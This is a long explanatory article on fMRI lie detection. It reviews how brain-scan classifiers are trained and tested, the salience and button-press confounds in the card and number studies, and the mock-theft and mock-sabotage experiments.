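# fMRI Lie Detection Across Contexts, and What Its Failures Say About a Shared Brain Signature of Truthfulness

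## How a brain-scan lie detector is built and tested

fMRI lie detection is the attempt to judge from a person's brain activity whether that person is lying. The abbreviation stands for functional magnetic resonance imaging, a method that tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. Research on it began in earnest in the early 2000s, partly out of dissatisfaction with the polygraph, which records bodily reactions such as breathing, heart rate and sweating that lying shares with ordinary nervousness. Researchers hoped that a measurement of the brain would come closer to the act of deceiving. By 2007 two companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, were already marketing the scans.

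fMRI lie detectors often do well within a single laboratory task. It is much less clear whether lying has a shared signature in the brain, meaning an activity pattern that appears when people lie in many different contexts and is absent otherwise. Whether the experiments provide evidence about such a signature depends on what the scanner measures and which data each accuracy figure is based on.

### From a question to a brain image

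*Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods* (Davatzikos, Ruparel and colleagues, 2005) describes one of the first detectors to work on individual people, and its procedure is typical. A student receives an envelope with two playing cards and $20. An experimenter tells him to admit having one card and deny having the other, and lets him choose which to deny. In the scanner, he sees cards on a screen for two seconds each and presses one button for "I have it" and another for "I don't". He is lying when he presses "I don't" for the card he chose to deny. Each of his two cards appears 24 times over about 14 minutes, mixed in with many others.

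An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. In *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* (Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues, 2009), a collection of essays from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the brain-imaging researcher Marcus Raichle explains the physiology. When a patch of brain becomes more active, blood flow to it rises by more than its oxygen use does, so the small veins draining it carry more oxygen than before. Haemoglobin disturbs a magnetic field only when it has lost its oxygen, so the extra oxygen makes the local image slightly brighter.

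The machine takes a picture of the whole brain every two seconds. Each picture is divided into voxels, which here are cubes about 4 millimetres on a side, and each voxel pools the activity of very many neurons. The signal is also indirect. Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues (2012), in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, note that it mainly reflects the input reaching groups of neurons, not what those neurons send on. The oxygen response is slow and runs over several pictures, so no picture can be matched to just one answer. Software instead estimates how strongly each voxel showed the expected rise and fall after each card. This gives one brain image per answer, 24 for lies and 24 for truths.

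Researchers traditionally next subtract the image for one condition from the image for another, which removes whatever the two have in common. In Raichle's example, subtracting the image for passively viewing words from the image for reading them aloud leaves the areas concerned with reading aloud. By the same logic, subtracting truth from lie should leave the areas concerned with lying, provided that the two kinds of trial differ in nothing else. Any other difference is a confound and stays in the difference image. Raichle also points to a difficulty particular to lie detection. A difference image from one person is noisy, so researchers normally average over a group, but the average hides the individual differences that matter when the question is about one suspect.

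### From brain images to a verdict

A classifier is a rule learned from labelled examples that sorts new activity patterns into "lie" or "truth". It looks at many voxels together and gives a verdict on a single image. In the simplest kind, the linear classifier, each voxel's activity *x* gets a weight *w*, and the rule adds up the products:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If the score exceeds a threshold, the verdict is "lie"; otherwise it is "truth". Training consists of finding weights and a threshold that sort the labelled examples well. Suppose that there are only two voxels, A and B, and six training trials (the numbers are invented):

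| Trial | Voxel A | Voxel B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lie | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lie | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Truth | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Truth | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Truth | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Voxel A alone can't distinguish lies from truths, since it takes the same three values for both. Voxel B tends to be lower for lies, but a reading of 3 occurs in both groups. With a weight of 1 on A and −1 on B, every lie scores at least 2 and every truth at most 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates all six trials. A new trial with A at 4 and B at 2 scores 2 and is classified as a lie, while one with A at 7 and B at 6 scores 1 and is classified as the truth. On a graph of A against B, this rule is a straight line with the lies on one side and the truths on the other.

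Voxel A gets as large a weight as voxel B, although A alone carries no information about lying. Perhaps the signals in both voxels rise and fall with the subject's alertness, and the classifier uses A only to cancel out that variation. A map of a classifier's weights is therefore a poor guide to where in the brain lying happens.

Many different lines would separate these six points. A support vector machine, which Mahmoudi and colleagues describe as a popular choice for fMRI, finds the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Davatzikos and colleagues used a version that allows the boundary to curve. They first reduced the data by averaging the voxels into 560 larger boxes, each 16 millimetres on a side. The curve seems to have mattered, since the curved method reached 87.9% and a linear method only 65.6% on the same data.

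### Held-out testing: new trials, new people, a new task

A classifier with hundreds of inputs and a flexible boundary can fit chance patterns in its training data that won't appear in new data. *Feature selection for fMRI-based deception detection* calls this overfitting a major challenge for the field, because a raw brain image can have hundreds of thousands of voxels. The classifier of Davatzikos and colleagues correctly sorted 99.3% of the answers it was trained on, but we learn very little from that. The important measure is accuracy on held-out data, meaning data not used in training.

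The easiest held-out test uses new trials from the same people. Davatzikos and colleagues set aside a random 1% of the answers, trained a classifier on the rest, and tested it on the ones set aside. They repeated this 30 times to get the 87.9% figure. But everyone tested had also supplied labelled answers for training. To test a suspect this way, an examiner would need some of the suspect's answers already known to be true or false, a practical limit that Davatzikos and colleagues acknowledge.

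Testing on new people removes that advantage. The team trained on 21 students, tested on the one left out, and repeated this until each of the 22 had been tested. Accuracy was 88.6%. One would normally expect a drop, and *Retrieving Binary Answers Using Whole-Brain Activity Pattern Classification*, which decoded silent yes-or-no answers one person at a time, predicts one for classifiers of its kind. None appeared, probably because the researchers had now averaged each student's lies into one image and truths into another, which removes a good deal of noise. The 88.6% is therefore the accuracy for images that each pool two dozen answers, and is weak evidence of how well the method would judge a single answer from a stranger.

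Both of these tests measure within-task accuracy, because the new trials and the new people all come from the same card game. Cross-task transfer is a harder test, in which researchers train a classifier on one task and apply it unchanged to another. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) give an example in *Multivariate cross-classification*. If a classifier trained on brain activity from seeing apples and bananas can also tell which of them a person is touching, then the activity has something in common across sight and touch. Success within each sense would not show this, because the brain might distinguish the two fruits by one pattern in vision and an unrelated pattern in touch.

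Kaplan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people either made or watched the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. In one region of the parietal lobe, classifiers could tell the gestures apart in both conditions, but a classifier trained on one condition failed on the other. A later team studying other hand actions did find transfer between making and watching in that region, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that a better method of selecting voxels may explain the difference. A failed transfer may therefore mean that there is no common pattern, or that the analysis missed it, for instance because the voxels that best separate lies from truths in the training task are not the ones that carry the common information.

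Successful transfer can also mislead. If one of two objects draws more attention both when people see it and when they hear it, a classifier may transfer from sight to hearing by tracking attention alone. Some loss of accuracy is normal even for a good marker. *Discovery and validation of biomarkers*, a paper on markers for pain treatment, states that diagnostic accuracy invariably falls in a new context, so the useful measure is how far it falls.

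### Counting the errors

A single accuracy figure mixes two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of liars a test flags, and specificity is the share of truth-tellers it clears. The new-people test above had 22 lie images and 22 truth images. The classifier flagged 20 of the lie images, a sensitivity of 90.9%, and cleared 19 of the truth images, a specificity of 86.4%. Those 39 correct verdicts out of 44 give the overall accuracy of 88.6%.

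These figures look less impressive when lying is rare. Suppose an employer uses a test with about this sensitivity and specificity to screen 100 people, 10 of whom are lying. It flags 9 of the liars but also around 12 of the 90 honest people, so more than half of the people it flags are honest. The task in the experiments also tends to be easier than the employer's. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, objects in the Academy's collection that the researchers in one early study knew every subject was lying on one set of questions and truthful on another, so the scan only had to show which set was which.

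Lowering the threshold catches more liars but also accuses more truth-tellers. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random lie above a random truth, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Suppose three lies score 9, 6 and 4, and two truths score 5 and 2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible lie-truth pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. The AUC is especially useful when subjects choose how often to lie. If someone tells the truth on 80% of trials, a rule that always answers "truth" has an accuracy of 80% but an AUC of only 50%.

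### Two test formats

The card game above is a direct comparison of lies with truths. The subject gives some false answers and some true ones, and the researchers look for the difference. In most such experiments the false answer is an instructed lie, one that the experimenter orders. Kanwisher denies that this is lying, since the subject is "simply doing what you are told", and prefers to call it an instructed falsehood. Other experiments use a chosen lie, one that the subject decides to tell, usually because lying brings a reward.

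The concealed information test instead detects whether a suspect recognises details of a crime. Suppose the police know that a burglar took a silver clock and have kept this out of the news. They show a suspect pictures of a clock, a necklace, a camera and a vase. An innocent person should respond to all four in much the same way, but the thief will recognise the clock, which is the critical item, and may respond to it more strongly. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* traces this effect to the orienting response, the reaction people have to something that stands out as significant. The test can work without the suspect saying anything false, and examiners only infer lying if the suspect denies knowing the item.

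Elizabeth Phelps, a psychologist contributing to the same collection as Kanwisher, ties the two formats to different brain processes. Familiarity tests rely on what is known about memory, while deception tests assume that the truth comes naturally, so a liar has to hold it back and a conflict arises. False memories can complicate familiarity tests. People who read a list of words such as "candy", "sugar" and "honey" often wrongly recall that "sweet" was on it, and Phelps reports that the hippocampus, a structure central to memory, does not distinguish such imagined items from real ones. If so, a suspect who has spent weeks picturing a crime scene might show some signs of having been there.

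### What a shared signature would have to do

Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, describe a neural signature as a map that gives every voxel in the brain a weight for a particular mental process. To score a new scan, researchers multiply each voxel's activity by its weight and add up the results, as in the two-voxel example. Guassi Moreira and Silvers insist that a signature be both sensitive and specific to its process, so a signature of lying must respond when people lie and must not respond to other mental processes.

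A shared signature must also appear in kinds of lies that weren't used to train the detector. A pattern learned from people denying that they have a playing card should also appear when someone denies a theft or misleads a business partner for money. Otherwise, the pattern may be specific to the card task.

A lie detector must also avoid responding when people do something similar without lying. Lying tends to take effort, and lies often concern salient items, which stand out to the subject whether or not the subject lies about them. A brain pattern that tracked effort could appear in one lying task after another and be mistaken for a signature of deception. Only a task that required the effort but no lie would reveal the mistake. Psychologists say a measure has discriminant validity if it does not respond to things other than its target. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging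 as lie detector* argues that inferring a mental process from a brain state is valid only if that state occurs with no other process, and that the known matches between brain states and mental states are many-to-many.

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, designed a control to separate lying from selfishness. A player who can see two ways of splitting some money sends a message to a partner who cannot see them. In one version, the message is a true or false claim about which option will earn the partner more. In the other, the player only states a preference for one of the options. The players, choices and payoffs are identical, so a selfish player can pursue the same money in both versions but can lie only in the first. A classifier that tracks deception should therefore perform at chance in the second.

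fMRI can meet demands of this sort for some mental states. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, developed a pattern for the unpleasant feelings that disturbing pictures cause, using 121 people, and tested it on 61 others. It told strong from weak emotion with 93.5% accuracy. It did not respond to physical pain, which speaks against its being a mere gauge of arousal. The 61 were looking at pictures too, however, so this is better evidence of specificity than of transfer to a new kind of task.

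### Truth, belief and the intent to deceive

Even a pattern that met both requirements would need interpreting, because "telling the truth" can refer to three things that a classifier might track: whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker means to deceive. These usually go together, but not always.

| What the speaker does | Is the statement true? | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker mean to deceive? |
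|---|---|---|---|
| Tells an ordinary lie | No | No | Yes |
| Makes an honest mistake | No | Yes | No |
| Tells a lie that happens to be correct | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tells the truth, expecting disbelief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speaks a false line in a play | No | No | No |

A brain scan can detect whether a statement is true only through what the speaker believes. Someone who is sincerely wrong about the date of a meeting presumably has the same kind of brain activity as someone who is right. A scan could still pick up disbelief in the statement or intent to deceive, but the standard experiments do little to separate the two, because in every lie the subject disbelieves the statement and is at least pretending to pass it off as true. A classifier trained on such trials could be using either.

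Some studies have tried to separate what a person believes from whether they intend to deceive. *Using fMRI to decode true thoughts independent of intention to conceal* examines whether a classifier can read the "yes" or "no" that a person privately thinks, regardless of whether the person intends to answer honestly. Such a classifier would detect belief. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* examines intent. Its subjects were free to lie or not, and some of them sent a true message because they expected the other player to distrust it and do the opposite. The study counts this as deception and concludes that activation patterns can reveal the aim to deceive even when the message is true. If so, a detector of false statements and a detector of deceptive intent would give different results for these people, and researchers looking for one brain signature of truthfulness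 have to decide which of the two they are trying to detect.

The same test applies to language models. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that is often a weighted sum like the one above, on a model's internal activations instead of voxels. To pass, a probe that separates true from false statements in one dataset must also detect new kinds of falsehood, without flagging text that only resembles them.

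## Playing-card lies: high accuracy on a single task

Davatzikos and colleagues reached 88% accuracy with a card game that grew out of a simpler one, also from the University of Pennsylvania. In *Brain Activity during Simulated Deception*, Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues (2002) had each volunteer pick one of three sealed envelopes. The volunteers did not know that all three held the same things, a $20 bill and the five of clubs. They memorised the card, hid it in a pocket and went into the scanner believing they could keep the money if they concealed the card's identity from a computer.

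Over 22 minutes they saw one card at a time, nearly always with the question "Do you have this card?", to which they answered "no". This answer was a lie for the five of clubs and the truth for the two of hearts, which appeared just as often. Filler cards appeared twice each, to make the sequence look random and reduce boredom. The ten of spades came with a different question, "Is this the 10 of spades?", as a check for anyone who was pressing "no" without reading.

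Averaged over 18 people, lies produced more activity than truths in the anterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring superior frontal gyrus. The anterior cingulate lies near the midline and becomes active when two responses compete. Motor and parietal areas on the left also responded more to lies, and no region responded more to truths. Langleben and colleagues took this to mean that truth is the brain's baseline and that a liar has to suppress it.

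But the two cards differed in more than whether the volunteer lied about them. The volunteer had picked the five of clubs, memorised it and put it in a pocket, and $20 seemed to depend on it. The two of hearts had no such importance. The extra activity could therefore have come from the card's salience rather than from lying.

### Two cards in the envelope

Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005), in *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*, changed the game to deal with this problem. In their version, described earlier, a student admits having one card and denies having the other. He had both cards, the five of clubs and the seven of spades, in his pocket, so both should have stood out. The researchers also gave him someone to deceive. One experimenter explained the game, and a second, who ran the scanner, told him to answer everything truthfully.

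The student saw 240 cards, and the correct button for each followed from the rules:

| Card on the screen | Times shown | Button | Lie or truth | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card he denies | 24 | No | Lie | 717 ms |
| The card he admits | 24 | Yes | Truth | 806 ms |
| Two of hearts (repeated filler) | 24 | No | Truth | 654 ms |
| Other cards (varied fillers) | 168 | No | Truth | 634 ms |

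The repeated filler let the researchers compare the lie with a second kind of truth, an honest "no" to an unimportant card. The students saw this card exactly as often as the card they were denying. The varied fillers again kept the students from seeing only the same three cards.

When the researchers subtracted the repeated filler from the lie, the pattern resembled those reported in other deception studies. Activity was higher in the inferior frontal gyrus (on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe) on both sides of the brain, near the midline of the frontal lobes, and in the right parietal lobe. When they subtracted the admitted card from the lie instead, no area showed a significant difference, and weak peaks in the left frontal lobe appeared only after they relaxed the threshold. The opposite subtraction, admitted card minus lie, showed large differences in parietal and motor areas,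 the cerebellum and the anterior cingulate.

The lie trials were identical in these comparisons, so whether lying appeared to activate the frontal and parietal lobes depended on which honest answers the researchers subtracted. Langleben and colleagues concluded that the task design, particularly the relative salience of the cards, had caused some of the activity that earlier work had attributed to deception.

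The attempt to match the cards for salience seems to have made the card students admitted more salient than the one they denied. Admitting a card took longer than denying one, and 11 of the 22 students in the main analysis reported deliberately concentrating on the card they were going to admit. The buttons probably added to the delay. Because 216 of the 240 cards called for "no", students had to break a habit to admit a card but not to lie. The slower admissions reverse the usual picture of lying as the harder response. Langleben and colleagues accepted that truth-telling is not always the default, but still thought lying was the more complex act, partly because the activity related to it was further forward in the frontal lobes.

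### What the 78% and the 88% measure

The 2005 experiment was also the first to measure how accurately fMRI could classify single answers from individual people. The researchers measured the average signal for every lie and every admission in 19 regions that had stood out in the group comparisons. They then fitted a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, like the linear classifier described earlier, and converts it into a probability. The final model used 14 of the regions and some interactions between them. It classified 78% of the answers correctly, with a sensitivity of 76%, a specificity of 80% and an AUC of 85%.

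Those figures come from the same 22 students whose answers the researchers used to fit the model. A statistical correction for overfitting lowered the accuracy only to 77%, but it re-estimated the weights without repeating the choice of regions, so it probably corrected too little. A test on four other students provides better evidence. The model was right 76.5% of the time, correctly identifying 69% of their lies and 84% of their truths. Four people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the model had detected a real difference between lies and truths in the game.

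The classifier may have detected something that had little to do with lying. The most informative region, in the left parietal lobe, had an AUC of 75% by itself and was more active when students told the truth. The second most informative, in the left premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, was also more active for truths. The left inferior frontal gyrus was more active for lies, but its AUC was only 65%. A classifier can use any difference between the two kinds of trial, and this one seems to have identified lies largely by the absence of activity that accompanied admissions. That activity could reflect honesty, but it could equally reflect the rare "yes" or the extra attention that students paid to the card they admitted. The researchers controlled for the responding hand by assigning some students to use the left and others the right, but every admission was still a "yes" and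 every lie a "no".

Davatzikos and colleagues reached the higher figure of 88% by reanalysing the scans of the same 22 students with a nonlinear classifier. The improvement came from combining information across the brain, since their single best box of voxels reached only 63%. The areas that contributed most included parts of the frontal and parietal lobes and the strips of cortex on both sides that control movement and register touch. The contribution from those strips would be expected if the classifier were partly detecting the button press, but it doesn't prove that it was. The 88% may also be slightly too high, because the team tried several ways of rescaling the images and reported that the others gave worse results. Choosing a method by its results on the test data tends to inflate accuracy.

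The 88% accuracy on people left out of training is impressive, because the classifier had to find a difference that held across students whose brains vary in shape and in how strongly they respond. But the left-out student had the same two cards in his pocket as the other 21, pressed "no" for nine cards out of ten, and had the same reason to concentrate on the card he would admit. Any of these similarities could have helped the classifier succeed on a new person without learning anything about deception.

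A small change to the game would test whether a classifier had learned to recognise lying or just rare "yes" answers. If a student had to claim falsely that he held a card he had never been given, his lie would be a rare "yes". A classifier that recognised lying should still flag it, while one that recognised rare "yes" answers should call it the truth. Neither team ran such a test. Davatzikos and colleagues claimed only that methods like theirs could learn patterns within a particular experimental set-up. They wrote that their main conclusion was not that a "universal classifier" could be built, and warned that performance might be significantly worse with a different study design.

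### Keeping the item and removing the lie

If frontal and parietal activity comes from lying, it should disappear when people see the same items without lying about them. *fMRI investigation of the cognitive structure of the Concealed Information Test* (Hakun, Seelig and colleagues, 2008) tested this with three women. The team included several researchers from the card studies, and No Lie MRI paid for part of the work.

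Each woman secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8 and pocketed the paper. In the scanner she saw the numbers 1 to 9, five times each, with the question "Do you have the number X?" She answered "no" every time, which was a lie only for the number she had chosen. This removed the button problem of the two-card game. It also made unfamiliarity an unlikely explanation, since everyone knows all the digits.

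The researchers then showed her the same numbers in two more conditions. In one, they asked no question and told her only to look. In the other, they asked "Is this number greater than 10?", to which the honest answer was always "no". In each condition, they compared brain activity for the chosen number with activity for the other numbers she could have chosen, using only the regions that had distinguished lies from truths in their two earlier card studies.

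When the women only looked at the numbers, the chosen number still produced the frontal and parietal response in all three. Hakun and colleagues described the pattern as virtually identical to the one for lying. With the irrelevant question, the whole pattern remained in one woman. In the other two, most of it disappeared, but the left inferior frontal gyrus still responded to the chosen number.

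Three people are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers compared the maps by eye at a lenient statistical threshold. A more serious problem is that the lying task always came first, so a woman who was supposed to be just looking may still have been thinking like someone with a number to hide. Hakun and colleagues doubted this because the full pattern did not persist through the irrelevant question in two of the women, although that task also came after the lying. But they also suggested that having to judge the size of a number could have broken the earlier frame of mind, in which case it may still have affected the looking task. The experiment does establish, at least for these three women, that the response did not require a false answer, or any answer.

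Gamer, Klimecki and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI-activation patterns in the detection of concealed information rely on memory-related effects*, avoided the order problem by never asking anyone to lie. Their 23 subjects each chose an envelope containing two critical items, the jack of spades and a 20-euro note. They memorised both, hid them in a pocket and agreed to keep them secret until the experiment ended. Just before the scan, an experimenter showed them two more items to memorise, the king of spades and a 100-euro note, which were not secret.

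In the scanner, the subjects saw these four items and eight irrelevant cards and notes, 20 times each. They pressed the same button for every picture to show that they had seen it. They were asked no questions, so they had no opportunity to lie. Even so, the critical items produced more activity than the irrelevant ones in the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides, the right supramarginal gyrus (part of the parietal lobe) and the supplementary motor area. Several deception studies, including the card experiments, had reported activity in these frontal and parietal areas. The critical items also slightly increased the subjects' skin conductance, one of the reactions a polygraph records.

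In three of the four regions, the king and the 100-euro note produced a response between those for the secret and the irrelevant items. The subjects had memorised these two items but had no reason to hide them, so memory alone seems to be enough for part of the effect. Gamer and colleagues suggest that the secret items produced more activity because people had processed them more deeply, having chosen the envelope and hidden its contents. Rarity may also add to the response, since only a third of the pictures showed a memorised item. But it cannot explain the difference between the secret and non-secret memorised items, which appeared equally often.

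In an earlier version of the experiment, the team had required subjects to conceal their knowledge when they responded. The critical items raised activity in the inferior frontal regions in both versions. At the usual threshold, no region showed a larger effect with concealment. A small area on the right did so only when the researchers relaxed the threshold, which suggests that competition between responses may strengthen the effect without being its main cause.

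This experiment removed the lie but not the intention to conceal, because the subjects were still keeping a secret. The left inferior frontal gyrus responded more to the secret items than to the other memorised ones, which could be a signature of concealment. Every subject also had the same jack and 20-euro note, and there was no uninformed group to show how people respond to those pictures when they have no special meaning.

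### What remains of the claim to read deception

Together, the two experiments make it unsafe to infer a lie from frontal and parietal activity in a test like the 2002 card game, where only one item matters to the subject. Someone who recognised that item, or had once picked it, could show the same response without lying. Hakun and colleagues wrote that if larger studies confirmed their result, the concealed information test would be "unable to specifically indicate a deceptive response".

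These results bear less directly on the 88% classifier, because neither experiment tested a trained classifier on trials without a lie. Both compared how active each region was, and two mental states can activate a region equally while producing different fine patterns within it. According to *Evidence of memory from brain data*, the level of activation gives only rudimentary information about a person's memory, and machine-learning methods can detect subtler patterns across networks of regions. A classifier might in principle distinguish lying about a number from looking at it, even though the activation maps look alike.

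In the two-card game, unlike the tests that Hakun and Gamer studied, both important cards were in the student's pocket, so a response to any memorised card should occur for lies and truths alike and largely cancel out. Memory is therefore a poor explanation of the 88%. More obvious explanations are the rare "yes" and the attention that students gave to the card they admitted. A better classifier would not solve this, because if every truth in the training data comes with a rare button press, no analysis of those data alone can show which of the two the classifier has learned.

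### The case for the card tests

Langleben and colleagues regarded 78% as a low estimate of what fMRI could do. They had made the truth as salient as the lie, or even more so, which shrank the difference between them, and the model still sorted most answers correctly. They expected larger effects from lies with real consequences. This could be right if higher stakes strengthen the response to lying itself. But higher stakes would also make the topic of the lie more salient. An innocent suspect may find a question about a murder extremely salient too, so extra accuracy that came from salience would not protect him.

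Defenders can also point to the left inferior frontal gyrus. It was more active for lies than for admissions in the two-card game, though only at the relaxed threshold, and it kept responding to the chosen number when the women in Hakun's study were judging whether a number was greater than 10. Hakun and colleagues proposed it as a possible marker of deception or concealed information, but the women were not deceiving anyone during that task. The region was more plausibly responding to the chosen number itself, which the researchers suggested had stayed salient. That would make it a useful marker of what someone knows or has picked, but not of deception.

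Detecting salience may be enough for some purposes. An investigator who wants to know which number a person wrote down can look for the one that stands out, whatever the reason. Langleben and colleagues noted in 2005 that salience, though a confound in the study of deception, could serve as a marker of concealed knowledge. The brain response would still need to be reliable, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports that most group studies found more prefrontal activity when people deceived or concealed knowledge, but that even studies with similar procedures failed to replicate one another fully.

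The best evidence for this practical use is a blind comparison with the polygraph, which the Pennsylvania group published in 2016 using data from July 2008 to August 2009. Each of 28 participants secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8, then denied writing it in a polygraph session and a scanner session, held two hours apart in varying order. Three polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years' experience, studied the polygraph charts. Three neuroscientists with no background in deception research studied the brain images after 15 minutes of training. Each expert had to name the hidden number without consulting the others.

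Guessing would succeed one time in six. The three polygraph examiners identified the number in 19, 20 and 20 of the 28 cases, and the three fMRI experts in 24, 25 and 24. An fMRI expert was about 24% more likely than a polygraph examiner to be right. In 17 cases, most of the polygraph examiners and most of the fMRI experts chose the same number, and it was always correct.

This is a good result for fMRI as a way to find a hidden number. It does not measure how well fMRI tells liars from honest people, because every participant lied about exactly one number and the experts knew it. The reported specificity of about 97% refers to the five other numbers each participant could have written, since the study had no honest participants. The experts' success also does not show that they were detecting deception. Their training included a picture of the frontal and parietal pattern from the group's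 earlier experiments, and Hakun's three subjects had shown that pattern when they only looked at their number. The researchers acknowledged this uncertainty but replied, reasonably, that it did not affect a comparison of fMRI and the polygraph on the same task. They also acknowledged that the lack of a real threat may have put the polygraph at a disadvantage, since it depends on bodily arousal.

The perfect score in the 17 cases is partly due to the number of possible answers. The majorities on both sides chose a wrong number in only one case, and it was left out of the count because they disagreed, choosing 3 and 8 when the right answer was 5. A question about whether a suspect is lying has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken tests will always agree.

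The same group had already tried to find the pattern outside card and number tasks. Hakun, Ruparel and colleagues (2008), in *Towards clinical trials of lie detection with fMRI*, scanned a newspaper reporter who was pretending to apply for a job. They had told him to use "whatever means necessary" to be hired, and he falsely claimed on his résumé that he had a degree from Notre Dame, had served in the Marines and had written a book. In the scanner he answered "yes" to questions about these three false claims and about three true facts. Team members who did not know which disputed claims were false looked for the frontal and parietal pattern.

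They found the frontal response for the lies about the book and the degree, but not for the lie about military service. That lie instead came with activity in the amygdala and hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory. The pattern researchers had derived from card games therefore missed one of three lies, even within a single scan of one person. One reporter is too small a sample to show how well the pattern transfers, and because all three disputed claims were false, the test could not have produced a false accusation.

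## A mock theft and a mock sabotage: the same test on a second crime

A group led by the psychiatrist Andrew Kozel developed an fMRI lie detection method on a staged theft, then tested it on a staged act of sabotage. The sabotage study included innocent people, which let the researchers measure how often the method accused them. In the theft, the method identified about 90% of the stolen objects. In the sabotage, it flagged every guilty person and two thirds of the innocent ones.

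### Finding the stolen object

Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, had each participant "steal" either a ring or a watch, put it in a locker, and then deny taking either while in the scanner. Someone who took the ring was therefore lying about the ring but telling the truth about the watch. The team promised each person an extra $50 if an observer could not tell when they were lying. Simpson (2008), in *Functional MRI Lie Detection*, reports that 60% of the participants said afterwards they had thought the crime was real, so the set-up was probably more convincing than a card game.

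The participants answered 80 different questions. Some were about the ring and some about the watch. Neutral questions, such as whether the person lived in the United States, had obvious answers, and control questions asked about minor wrongdoing. Participants answered both kinds truthfully. They denied taking either object, so the lie and the truth were both denials. This avoids the main flaw of the two-card game, in which participants always lied by answering "no" and made admissions by answering "yes".

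The method is simpler than the classifiers used on the card data. Kozel and colleagues first scanned 30 people, the model-building group, and looked for places where lies produced more activity than truths. They kept three regions, one in the anterior cingulate and two in the prefrontal cortex. To judge a person, they subtracted activity during the neutral questions from activity during the ring questions, and did the same for the watch questions. They then counted how many voxels in the three regions passed a statistical threshold in each comparison. They took the object with more active voxels to be the one the person was lying about. If the ring questions activated 120 voxels and the watch questions 45, they would conclude that the person took the ring.

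This rule identified the right object for 28 of the 30 people (93%), but the researchers had chosen the regions using the same 30 brains. A better measure is the result for a new group of 31, the model-testing group, where the rule was right for 28 (90%).

As in the hidden-number test, everyone lied about exactly one item, so that figure is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity. Guessing would have been right half the time. Someone who had taken nothing would still have received a verdict of "ring" or "watch" unless the two counts were equal.

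As in the first card game, the item people lied about was also the one they had chosen and hidden. Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014), in *Functional MRI-based lie detection*, note that merely selecting the ring rather than the watch may make it more salient and leave a richer memory of it. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience raises the same problem in its brief *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016). The experiments of Hakun and Gamer show that the concern is realistic.

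### The same theft on another scanner

The 2005 study used one scanner, and all 61 participants came from the area around Charleston, South Carolina. In *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception*, Kozel, Laken and colleagues (2009) repeated the mock theft in Dallas with a different scanner and new participants. They kept the three brain regions from the 2005 study and the rule for comparing them.

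The researchers scanned 30 people and excluded one who had taken medication the night before. The method identified the stolen object for 25 of the other 29, or 86%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies compatible with that result, runs from 68% to 96%.

Bias in reading the scans is unlikely to explain this success. Software did almost all the analysis, and the analyst only had to mark the approximate position of one landmark in the brain. Kozel and Steven Laken each ran the analysis separately and reached the same verdict on all 29 people. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether Kozel knew which object each person had taken. Laken had a stake in the result, since he was the president of Cephos, which had licensed the method, but he did not know who had taken which object and had never met the participants.

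Kozel and colleagues concluded that their findings did not depend on the scanner, the location or the group of people. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because both machines were 3-tesla Philips scanners and groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a moderate drop in accuracy. Still, the replication makes it hard to dismiss the original result as a fluke. Activity in those three regions tends to differ between a stolen object and one left in the drawer.

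But the crime, the instructions and nearly all the questions were the same in Dallas as in Charleston. The replication therefore measured accuracy within one task, and any response to choosing and hiding an object would have appeared in both cities along with the response to lying.

### The sabotage and the envelope

In *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime*, Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2009) tried the method on a scenario closer to a real investigation. They split healthy adults at random into two groups. People in the Mock-crime group picked up an envelope from a researcher, and they also had to damage and steal some compact discs with incriminating video footage on them. People in the No-crime group did neither.

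The researchers told both groups to give the same account of themselves, that they had picked up an envelope but had not sabotaged any video evidence. Which part of it was a lie depended on the group:

| | Mock-crime group | No-crime group |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged and stole the discs? | Yes | No |
| Picked up an envelope? | Yes | No |
| Says they picked up an envelope | Truth | Lie |
| Denies the sabotage | Lie | Truth |

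Everyone lied about one event and told the truth about the other, much as in the theft experiments. Unlike those experiments, this study included innocent participants, but none who were honest throughout. When the scan flagged someone in the No-crime group for lying about the sabotage, that person was actually lying about an envelope during the scan.

After the questions about the sabotage, participants did the ring-or-watch test. The researchers wanted to know whether success on this test could show which participants' sabotage verdicts were valid. Simpson describes the reasoning, which dates from the 2005 paper. An examiner would first give a suspect the ring-or-watch test and go on to the real topic only if the scan could separate that person's lies from their truths.

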